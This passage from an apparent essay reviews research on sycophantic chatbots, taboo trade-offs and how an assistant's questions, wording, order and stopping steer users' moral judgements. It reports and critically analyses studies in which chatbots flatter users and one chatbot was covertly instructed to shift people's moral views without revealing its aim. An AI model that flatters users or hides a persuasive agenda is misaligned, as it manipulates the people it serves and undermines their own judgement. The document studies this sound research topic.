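Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies as better and trusted it more. In experiments with imagined conflicts, whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference to these judgements, nor did whether people thought a human had written it.

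In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain how this happens. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the results. The daughter's assistant, for example, could leave her brother out entirely without saying anything false about him.

People can often tell when a chatbot is being sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones. The gap in uncritical agreement was wider in moral conversations than in personal ones. But recognising flattery may not protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,800 participants. Some saw a warning above the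 chat that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw this warning with a statement of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots and had no group that used neither, so their results don't show that people would be better off without the chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much money to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who used it moved away from their first leaning, and the two sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than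 without it. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had no clear effect in either direction.

These findings are compatible, because flattery can be worse than honest disagreement and still come with enough information to be better than nothing. The decisions also differed. Someone choosing how much to give away has little reason to misdescribe the choice, but in a quarrel the chatbot gets only one side, and the missing considerations are often the other person's. Moving away from a first leaning also doesn't prove that someone reflected well, although the ordinary chatbot did make people more accurate on problems with right answers. The result is reassuring about everyday decisions, but much less so about the daughter's argument with her brother.

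The studies also had conflicting results on what users want. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as current models give them and dislike more.

A chatbot instructed to change someone's moral judgements can do so without flattery. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and others with a neutral one. After talking to the first chatbot, they judged the scenarios more strictly or more leniently, as intended, and the shift was larger two weeks later. They didn't notice the attempt and found both chatbots equally convincing. The sample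 is small, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to change people's moral views. But if people don't notice deliberate persuasion, they are unlikely to notice an assistant's unintended tendency to favour healthy boundaries.

### Losing the practice of moral judgement

People who hand over their moral decisions to chatbots may gradually lose the skill of making them, a concern Landes and colleagues raised about authority machines. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this moral deskilling in 2015. She compared moral judgement to a craft, and thought technology could also strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it for that purpose.

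Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill disempowers people only when the skill is essential to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to them or acting on it. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. Moral judgement is a strong candidate for an essential skill. A navigator can check the GPS against the coastline, but someone who can't judge moral questions has no obvious way to tell whether an assistant's answer is good.

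There is little direct evidence that chatbots are causing this loss. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, some of the most dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some people said they couldn't think for themselves. But many such users were in crisis, and their difficulties may have led them to the chatbot. The study examined single conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone's judgement had declined. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than less frequent users did. This counts slightly against the idea that regular use makes people passively accept flattery, but it could also mean that regular users defer to AI more readily. Neither study tested how well people judge moral questions on their own.

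The risk probably depends on what people delegate. The daughter could save herself some tedious reading by asking an assistant to compare the inspection reports of five care homes. But if she asks it to write the message telling her father that he is moving, she also avoids working out what she owes him an explanation for, and she may not know what to say when he calls about it.

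## Questioning values that people refuse to trade

An assistant often asks people to weigh one thing they care about against another. Someone with a protected value, one they refuse to trade, may think it is wrong to weigh it at all. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that parents asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, describe sacred values, which people refuse to trade, as ones that a moral community treats as infinitely important. Secular values can be sacred in this sense, such as racial equality or, for a libertarian, individual freedom. The paper draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some comparisons undermine one of the things compared. A man who works out how much money he would take to end a friendship is already less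 of a friend, even if he decides that no offer is high enough. An assistant that prompts this calculation by asking him for the figure is partly responsible for the harm, even though it only asked a question.

### What happens when people consider the trade

Tetlock and colleagues call the exchange of a sacred value for money or another ordinary good a taboo trade-off. In their first experiment, they asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling routine things, such as food or a lawyer's services, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones, though libertarians, unlike the other groups, were hardly outraged by the taboo purchases.

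The students also rated their willingness to volunteer for a campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of purchases and half answered after. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 for those who answered before and 5.6 for those who answered after, although none had agreed to sell anything. Tetlock and colleagues call the desire to reaffirm a value moral cleansing, and they call this result the mere-contemplation effect because thinking about a taboo trade-off is enough to prompt that desire.

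In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on saving a five-year-old boy or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Most readers wanted him to save the boy, but average outrage was higher when he chose to do so after long thought (3.43) than when he chose quickly (1.51).

The evidence for cleansing is weaker than the evidence for outrage, because the effect was fairly small and the results concern only what people said they would do. Tetlock and colleagues also offer another explanation: the list of purchases may have made a market in babies seem like a real threat, and people wanted to stop it. On either explanation, a question about a protected value can leave someone more committed to it without teaching them anything about it.

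Questions that don't mention money can also have this effect. In another experiment, some students considered how the life of Jesus might have gone differently, for instance if Joseph had not believed the angel and Jesus had grown up without a father. Others considered everyday claims based on the same reasoning, such as that people whose fathers leave early develop different personalities. Christian fundamentalists were much angrier about the claims concerning Jesus, and they also expressed the strongest intention to do more for religious causes in the coming year. A consider-the-opposite prompt involves the same kind of "what if", so a devout user may hear it as an insult to her faith.

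### Taboo and tragic choices

A tragic trade-off is a choice between two protected values. In one version of the hospital story, the director had one liver and two dying boys. Readers were less outraged when he took a long time to choose than when he chose quickly. His hesitation had counted against him when the choice was between a life and money, but here it showed that he took both lives seriously.

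In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) asked 84 students in Zurich to imagine making several decisions. In one taboo choice, the student was president of a village council, choosing between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. Students rated the difficulty of the taboo choices at 2.34 out of 7, compared with 2.89 for an ordinary choice between job offers and 5.25 for the tragic choices. The taboo choices were slightly more upsetting than the job offers but easier to make, apparently because the protected value determined the answer. The students seemed to regard the protected options as only moderately sacred, so the pattern might be stronger for values people hold more dearly. Designers therefore shouldn't treat an instant answer as evidence that the person hasn't thought about the question.

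A question can turn one kind of trade-off into the other. If the assistant asks the daughter whether she would sell her father's house for $300,000 while he still hopes to stay in it, she is likely to be offended. If it asks whether she would sell the house to pay for a nurse to be with him every night, she may think about it for a week. The price could be the same, but in the second case she is weighing his home against his safety. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade they would have called outrageous once someone presents it as tragic or routine. Some opponents of a market in organs, for example, softened when persuaded that it would save lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not be driven to sell their own.

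It is hard to tell whether such a question clarifies the choice or manipulates the person. In the hospital story, the director could have spent the million dollars on recruiting talented doctors, who would presumably have saved other children. The story mentioned salaries but not those children. Mentioning them would have been just as accurate and would have made the same choice look tragic. An assistant can nearly always redescribe money as something it could buy, so it could make almost any taboo trade-off sound tragic. The question is fair only if the money would go to the other protected value and there is no easier way to pay for it. For example, if the daughter's brother has offered to pay for the nurse, the dilemma the assistant describes is not real.

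### Asking for counterexamples

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) came closest to a Socratic test of a protected value. Baron and Leshner suspected that people call a value absolute without looking for exceptions, much as they might agree that all apples are red. If so, asking them for an exception should be enough to change their answer.

In the first of seven experiments, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including cutting down an old-growth forest and buying clothes made by children. The students said whether each action could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or would never be acceptable. They answered "never" 57% of the time. She then asked them to try to think of a benefit that would make each action they had ruled out acceptable. They thought of one for 53% of these actions, but changed their answer for only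 about 10%. Most of those who thought of an exception evidently did not think it refuted their answer.

Values looked more absolute when people had only two answers to choose from. In the second experiment, people could also say that an action was wrong as a general rule but allowed exceptions, and they did so 28% of the time. Another 38% of the time, they still said they couldn't imagine any acceptable case. The third experiment combined these finer options with the request for counterexamples. People who found a counterexample gave up their absolute refusal 40% of the time, compared with 5% for those who didn't. But the overall share of protected answers fell only from 57% to 54%, because people also came to see some actions as unacceptable that they had at first been willing to accept.

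The fourth experiment tested whether the change carried over to other issues. It had 63 participants and eight issues. Some people looked for counterexamples on all eight, some on four, and a control group answered the questions twice. Among those who worked on four issues, protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues but went from 46% to 47% on the other four. People who found exceptions to some absolutes did not go on to look for exceptions to the others.

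The search for counterexamples also carried over slightly to how much harm participants would cause to prevent a greater harm. In one case, a vaccine would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill some others, and participants gave the largest number of deaths they would accept. After the search, the harm they would accept rose by an average of 2.5% of the harm prevented, or about 25 deaths in the vaccine case. It fell by 2.2% where they had not searched. The difference was only just significant, and Baron and Leshner used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

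In most of the counterexamples, people offered to give up some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as one species to save several. Baron and Leshner note that their questions about vaccines and species, which came first, may have suggested this. A person who would let one forest go to save ten has given up the claim that no benefit could be great enough to justify losing a forest, but she might refuse money for one as firmly as before.

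Raz's account of obligation helps explain how she can do both. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) describes his view that some obligations are "protected reasons", which give someone a reason to act and also a reason to disregard certain considerations against acting. Such an obligation needn't be especially strong. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch can give way when an elderly relative urgently needs help, but it might still rule out cancelling for a better invitation. If protected values work like this, someone who says "not for any money" is telling the assistant which reasons she won't consider, and a counterexample involving some other reason doesn't show that she has contradicted herself.

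The remaining experiments tested these absolute values in other ways. When two protected government programmes competed for money, people called neither cut immoral in 66% of cases, although in 23% they said that such choices could always be avoided. People also accepted very small risks to things they had called absolute. In the last experiment, they allowed an action more than half the time when it had a one in ten million chance of causing a single instance of harm. They may have treated such a small chance as zero.

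Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", which goes somewhat beyond their results. The experiments were small, most participants were students, and they gave their new answers minutes after their old ones. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told people that they could possibly imagine a great enough benefit if they tried, which hinted at the expected answer. The researchers did not ask anyone to look for reasons to keep a value absolute. Few participants probably had a personal stake in a dam or a steel mill.

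Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of a possible deal over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who considered the programme sacred supported the deal less, and felt angrier about it, when it included a payment of $40 billion to Iran. Studies of Palestinians and Israelis and of Indonesians had similar results. However, *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that earlier work mostly involved low stakes, and that people must defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because no one has unlimited resources for every cause. These findings suggest that people can often accept exceptions to an absolute value when they look for them themselves, but may hold to it more firmly when someone offers them money to give it up.

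### Accommodate, examine or revise

An assistant could accept a protected value as given and help its holder live by it. The best argument for this is that some commitments are part of who a person is, or of what a faith is, rather than hypotheses to test. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to prefer her, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". A believer may likewise use her faith to judge everything else, so someone who asks what evidence would make her drop it misunderstands its role in her life. She can still examine her faith from within by asking what it requires in a particular case. Priests and rabbis spend much of their time on such questions, and an assistant could ask them too.

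In practice, people are also bad at recognising real exceptions, especially when they are tired or someone is pressing them. Baron and Leshner mention that political terrorists generally believe they serve a greater good and almost always turn out to be wrong, so it is better never to make the exception. Leaving a value alone needn't end the conversation. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, notes that some negotiators deal with conflicts over such values by working on more tangible issues instead.

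An assistant can't accommodate two protected values at once when they conflict. Accommodation would also protect commitments that harm other people. For example, a father might regard family honour as part of who he is and refuse to speak to a daughter who married outside the faith. Honour may define him, but his refusal deprives his daughter of her father.

Helping people revise their values looks most attractive for protected values, the ones they refuse to trade for anything else. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, argues that these values are often moralistic, meaning that people try to impose them on others regardless of the others' real interests. He adds that they often come with false beliefs and that reflection can weaken them. In public decisions, one person who gives a forest infinite value can outweigh everyone else in a survey, and two people with opposing absolute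 values can make any decision impossible. Baron and Leshner therefore propose a kind of "cognitive therapy" that uses questions about counterexamples, conflicts with other absolute values and cases of tiny risk. They think it might also relieve people of guilt that doesn't survive reflection.

But an assistant that sets out to loosen a value assumes from the start that it is too rigid, and all three proposed questions push in that direction. The approach may not work either, since Sloman and Vives found that explaining a policy didn't change people's views when protected values were involved. The assistant should still correct false beliefs. If the father wrongly thinks that his daughter's marriage bars her from the family's place of worship, the assistant should tell him. When a value burdens other people, they or their representatives can argue against it openly, so a chatbot doesn't need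 to challenge it by feigning curiosity.

A middle position is for an assistant to question a protected value when the person who holds it asks. They may have begun to doubt the value, or may want to know whether they hold it as strictly as they say. Baron and Leshner's results suggest that some people will find they hold it less strictly, and someone who asked to be questioned has less reason to feel insulted. This seems the best default for private decisions.

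A user who asks the assistant about a care home hasn't invited it to question everything she holds sacred, so it has to ask permission first. This is difficult because, if contemplating the trade is what does the damage, the assistant has to ask without describing the trade. It could ask whether she wants to explore what might change her mind or how to keep her commitment, and help her keep it if she hesitates. She might still agree to the questioning only out of politeness, and some users will feel that by asking for reasons the assistant has already taken a side.

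### Three questions about a family grave

A woman's family has buried its dead in a corner of the family farm since 1911. A quarry company wants to run a road through that corner and has offered to buy it and move the remains to the town cemetery. She tells the assistant that she will never sell.

The assistant could ask someone who refuses to trade something she values, "How much would they have to offer?" This assumes that she has a price and that no offer has reached it yet. That is sometimes true, because people call things non-negotiable as a bargaining tactic. But if she means what she says, the assistant is asking her to do what she objects to. The answer "No amount" would tell it nothing new, and she might reasonably stop trusting it.

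The assistant could instead ask, "Would you sell if it were the only way to pay for an operation your brother needed?" This assumes that she owes something to the living as well as the dead, and that the two duties can be compared, which turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. She may need to face the question if her brother is ill. If he is healthy, a "yes" shows only that she can imagine an exception, and the assistant would be wrong to treat it as a first step towards selling to a quarry.

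A third question is, "What does looking after the grave require of you?" Asking this doesn't challenge her commitment. She might say that the family has to stay together and that someone has to visit. She could then wonder whether a cemetery plot, which her mother could reach without crossing a field, would serve them better. Or she might say that they were promised that ground and that the matter is closed.

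This question also assumes that the grave matters because of something else that could be put into words. Ruttan (2021) notes that places which represent a sacred value can themselves inspire reverence and awe. For this woman, the ground itself may be sacred, with no further purpose that a better plot could serve. If the assistant keeps asking what the grave is for, it may persuade her to give up the grave for the sake of a purpose she named only because she was asked.

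The third question is still the best one to ask first, since she can answer it without considering a sale. The assistant should ask about her brother only if he needs the money or she wants to test herself, and should not mention the price unless she brings it up.

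## How the choice of questions steers the answers

An assistant with no opinion about the quarry could ask the woman any of the three questions about her family's grave. One would lead her to think about a price, another about her brother's health and the third about her mother's visits. People often form their preferences while answering, so what she thinks about is likely to affect her decision, even if the assistant gives no advice and says nothing false.

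An assistant can steer someone through the topics it raises, their order, the words it uses, the answers it follows up and when it stops. A reviewer who read the questions one at a time might catch a loaded word but would probably miss the other four, because they depend on the whole conversation.

### Topics

A toy model, which simplifies human judgement drastically, shows how the choice of topics could work. Suppose that a person's judgement is the average of the considerations she has brought to mind. Each reason for an option counts as +1 and each reason against it as −1. With *f* reasons for and *a* reasons against:

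judgement = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*f* + *a*)

The daughter has three reasons for moving her father into the care home: he has fallen twice, she can't lift him, and the home has staff at night. She also has three against: he wants to stay, she made him a promise, and he knows his neighbours. If all six matter equally and she thinks of them all, her judgement is 0. It stays at 0 if the assistant asks about two of each. But if the assistant asks about three reasons for the move and one against, her judgement becomes (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.5. Each question in that lopsided conversation is fair, so she would have no reason to object to any of them.

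The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people answer survey questions in roughly this way, by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. Real people also think of things nobody asked about. The daughter would remember her promise even if the assistant didn't mention it. The choice of topics should therefore matter most to people who have given a question little thought.

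Asking the same number of questions about each side doesn't solve the problem. If there were five good reasons for the move and one against, the daughter would reach (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = +0.67 after full reflection, but 0 after one question about each side.

Counsellors face this problem in practice. The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing for people unsure about changing something, such as how much they drink. The counsellor draws out the client's own arguments for change. Miller and Rose (2013), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, contrast this with a balanced list, in which the client explores the pros and cons equally. They conclude that for people still undecided, the balanced list tends to weaken commitment to change, while drawing out arguments for change tends to promote it.

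The toy model suggests one possible reason. A man who arrives with three reasons to stop drinking and one to carry on is at +0.5. If the counsellor helps him list three reasons in each column, he drops to 0. The exercise treats both sides alike but still moves him. Whether it has misled him depends on whether he cared about the two extra reasons or came up with them to fill the column.

### Order

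Human judgements, unlike a plain average, often depend on the order in which considerations arrive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave trolley cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and a version of the footbridge case, in which someone either pushes a man into danger or drops him there with a lever. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

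People who judged the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2. Those who had just judged pushing or dropping gave it 4.2, on the other side of the midpoint. Order had a much smaller effect on pushing, which scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People seemed to adjust their opinion of the switch to fit what they had already said about the push, but seemed less willing to do the reverse.

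Order also affected whether people distinguished between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave it the same rating as pushing, compared with 45% when pushing came first. An assistant that checks for conflicts by comparing a user's judgements might therefore find a difference in one order and none in the other.

The philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike in one order and 56% in the other. This gap was larger than for other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements. In the earlier study, half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each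 case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. An assistant therefore can't expect to remove the effect by telling users to take their time and think about both sides.

The evidence on general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no detectable difference. But the choice of case did affect views on another principle. Of the philosophers who had judged the version with the lever, 32% said that harming one person to help several is better when done face to face than when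 done less personally, compared with 22% of those who had judged pushing.

The daughter's first answer might likewise shape how she thinks about the house, whether that answer is about the heart operation her father refused or the night she found him on the floor. Formal models of reflective equilibrium also reach different conclusions when they start from different commitments. The assistant has to ask something first, and whatever it asks may influence her conclusion.

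### Wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also described the same outcomes in different words. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme is certain to save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each programme. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%.

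These answers may be less irrational than they look. The psychologist Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it appears. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case each person read. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those the other wording had produced in the first case, as if people were keeping close to their earlier answers.

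An assistant chooses words whenever it repeats something back to the user. "Giving up his house" and "moving somewhere with help at night" could describe the same plan. A designer can look out for phrases like these, but less obvious words can also influence people. In 1975, the psychologists Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway had students mark which statements about religious behaviour were true of them. For one group, the statements favourable to religion included "on occasion", which made them easy to accept, while the unfavourable ones included "frequently". For a second group, the adverbs were swapped. The first group accepted more of the favourable statements than the second, and afterwards described themselves as more religious.

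The students had apparently treated their own answers as evidence about themselves, since they had learned nothing new and heard no arguments. The daughter might do the same. Almost anyone who has looked after a frail parent would say yes if asked whether they had ever resented it. But after saying yes, she might begin to see herself as a resentful daughter and to think the move is for her own benefit.

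### Follow-ups

People say far more in a conversation than an assistant can ask about. If the daughter mentions that she is worn out and that her father loves his garden, the assistant has to ask about one of these first, and it may never get back to the other. Suppose that in the toy model she has named two reasons for the move and two against, so her judgement is 0. The assistant asks about her tiredness, and she realises that she has started making mistakes at work. This gives her a third reason for the move, and her judgement rises to (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = +0.2. A question about the garden might instead have lowered it to −0.2.

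The psychologist Carl Rogers tried harder than most to avoid directing people. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946), he described a non-directive approach in which the therapist listens and reflects back what the client has said, without advising or interpreting. In 1966, Charles Truax published an analysis of recordings from one of Rogers's own long, successful cases. Raters found that Rogers responded with more empathy and warmth to some kinds of remark, such as those that showed insight, than to others. Most of the kinds he favoured became more common as the therapy went on, and most of the others did not.

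The analysis covered only one client, and a recovering client might show more insight whatever the therapist does, so it can't show that Rogers's warmth caused the change. It is better evidence that he responded selectively, despite his commitment to letting clients lead.

A questioner may not know what they are selecting for. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller recalls demonstrating his counselling to people who kept interrupting to find out why he had asked a particular question and how he had chosen which of the client's remarks to reflect. While answering, he discovered that he had been following rules he wasn't aware of. Motivational interviewing makes this selection deliberate. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose (2009) attribute part of its effect to the way counsellors draw out and reinforce whatever clients say in favour of change.

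A designer can ask a language model why it chose a question, but the model's explanation may not describe what produced the question. Its habits come from training, and perhaps nobody decided that it should ask more about exhaustion than about gardens.

An assistant can also misstate a person's answer in a follow-up question. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their answers are changed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues in Sweden. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper that covered statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, leaving the opposite statements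 next to the ratings they had already given.

An experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale would now see her answer recorded as agreeing that it should be permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, even when the experimenters asked afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Three independent raters read the participants' explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of these people had started with clear opinions. The missed reversals moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings went unnoticed. People who felt strongly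 about a particular statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were not.

Hall and colleagues never argued for anything. They summarised what the person supposedly thought and asked for an explanation, much as an assistant does when it begins a question with "You said earlier that". If a language model garbled one of the daughter's remarks, it might lead her to find reasons for a view she had never held, which is another reason to quote her exact words. However, people in the experiment had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in themselves, and a sentence is easy to misread when only a word or two has changed. They might be more suspicious of a chatbot's paraphrase. The experimenters also revealed the trick at the end, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions would have lasted.

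### Stopping

An assistant that chooses its topics at random could still steer people by when it stops asking. Suppose it is ready to ask about all six of the daughter's reasons in random order, but stops as soon as her average in the toy model rises above 0, which it takes as a sign that she has made up her mind.

Three reasons for and three against can come in 20 patterns. In 10 of these, the first question is about a reason for the move, so the conversation ends after that question. In another five, her average rises above 0 later. In the last five it never does, and it is exactly 0 after all six questions. Three-quarters of the conversations therefore end in favour of the move, and none ends against it. If the assistant had stopped as soon as her average fell below 0, three-quarters would have ended against the move.

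A designer might build in a rule like this by accident, for example by instructing the AI to finish when the user seems satisfied. That instruction would favour whichever conclusion brought relief sooner, which might be choosing the care home for one person and putting off the decision for another. The values-card interview had a similar weakness, since it ended as soon as the Christian participant gave a qualified yes.

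Users also end conversations themselves. The daughter may close the app as soon as she has said what she hoped to say. A fixed number of questions would keep the assistant from stopping at a convenient moment, but it might also cut her off just as she remembered something important.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

None of these routes requires bad intentions, but a chatbot told to change people's minds can use them all. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, for example, Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to shift 53 people's moral judgements. Each participant read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions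 to make ratings above 5 more lenient and ratings below 5 stricter. For the other four, a second chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

According to the instructions in the appendix, both chatbots had to adopt a "neutral position" and end their turns with a question, so neither feature distinguished the persuader from the harmless chatbot. The persuader had to present its points "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user", and never reveal which way it was pushing. It emphasised things like foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences to make someone stricter, and motives, pressure and the chance of putting things right to make someone more lenient. It might ask one participant who else had hoped for the promotion and another what the manager's family expected of him, both of which are sensible questions about the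 case.

Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither the rise from 4.4 to 4.7 nor the fall from 7.0 to 6.8 was statistically significant.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the shift was persuasion. The first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed people, which was nearly always towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become milder the second time even without persuasion (regression to the mean). To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at high and low ratings from the rounds with the harmless chatbot. These didn't change significantly over the five minutes, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

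Whether the effect lasts is less certain. Over the next two weeks, high ratings from the harmless rounds fell significantly, while those from the persuasion rounds held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two kinds of round narrowed. Their overall index of persuasion was still higher for the persuasion rounds after two weeks, but it counted both rises and falls towards the middle as successes in those rounds, while letting them cancel out in the harmless ones.

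The harmless chats used for comparison also weren't about morality. People who talked about cats didn't spend five minutes thinking about the manager, and discussing him with anyone might have made an extreme rating milder. Enríquez's Socratic chatbot, for example, made people's political positions more moderate without arguing for either side. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without trying to change the rating.

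Participants liked both chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion. But someone could notice persuasion and not mind it, and these ratings didn't measure whether the chatbot seemed to have an aim. They do suggest that how pleasant or convincing a chatbot seems is not a reliable sign of whether it is trying to change users' minds.

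### Conversations that follow one moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning people to GPT-4o chatbots that steered them toward different judgments. One chatbot followed a deontological approach, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other a utilitarian one. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

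Someone who rejects a harmful act may be following a rule, or may simply doubt that the act would do enough good. To separate these, half the dilemmas described harm that would produce a better outcome overall, and half described harm that wouldn't. The standard calculation gives each person two scores:

*U* = share of harmful acts rejected when the harm isn't worth it − share rejected when it is

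*D* = share rejected when the harm is worth it ÷ (1 − *U*)

*U* measures sensitivity to consequences, and *D* measures reluctance to cause harm whatever the consequences. For example, someone who rejected nine of the ten acts that weren't worth it and four of the ten that were would have a *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The deontological chatbot raised people's *D* by about one standard deviation and left *U* roughly unchanged. The utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. Roughly three-quarters of each shift remained two weeks later. Because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, regression to the mean can't explain why the groups moved apart. But the final round used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered the answers they had settled on without adopting the principle behind them.

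The second study involved 274 Americans, including a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then gave their opinion of 11 proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that by increasing people's deontological inclinations, the deontological chatbot made them less willing to vote for any of the policies, from freedom of choice on abortion to the use of torture in interrogating terrorists. They found no comparable effect for the utilitarian chatbot. These estimates depend partly on the link between people's scores and their opinions of the policies, and that link could have other causes, such as religion. If the estimates are right, a conversation about one moral problem can affect people's views on others it didn't cover.

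### Separating questions from arguments

Neither study separates the effect of questions from that of arguments, so the arguments alone could in theory have produced the whole effect. Teng and colleagues' persuader had to offer comparisons and one or two principles along with its questions, and Lyu and colleagues think that people internalised the chatbots' arguments.

In Argyle and colleagues' study, a chatbot that asked reflective questions shifted political views about as much as the ones that argued. Salancik and Conway used no arguments and still changed people's reports of how religious they were, though such reports are not judgements about right and wrong.

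Asking is hard to separate completely from arguing because a question can contain an argument. For example, a daughter might be deciding whether her father should move. "Did you know that many people his age die within a year of breaking a hip?" gives her a reason for the move in the form of a question. "What would happen if he fell at night?" supplies no facts, but it may bring up a danger she hadn't considered. "What happened the last time he fell?" asks only for something she already knows, but it still makes her think about the fall when she could have been thinking about his garden.

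## Whether a questioning assistant can be neutral

Even a question that contains no facts can direct someone's attention, so an assistant can't avoid influencing the people it questions. Lara argues that it can still be neutral. Whether he is right depends partly on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have distinguished several meanings of the word while arguing about how a state should treat citizens who disagree about the good life.

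### Aim, justification and effect

A designer is neutral in aim if she isn't trying to lead users to any particular answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Rawls's version of this idea for governments, which is that a state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is someone's overall view of what is right and good.

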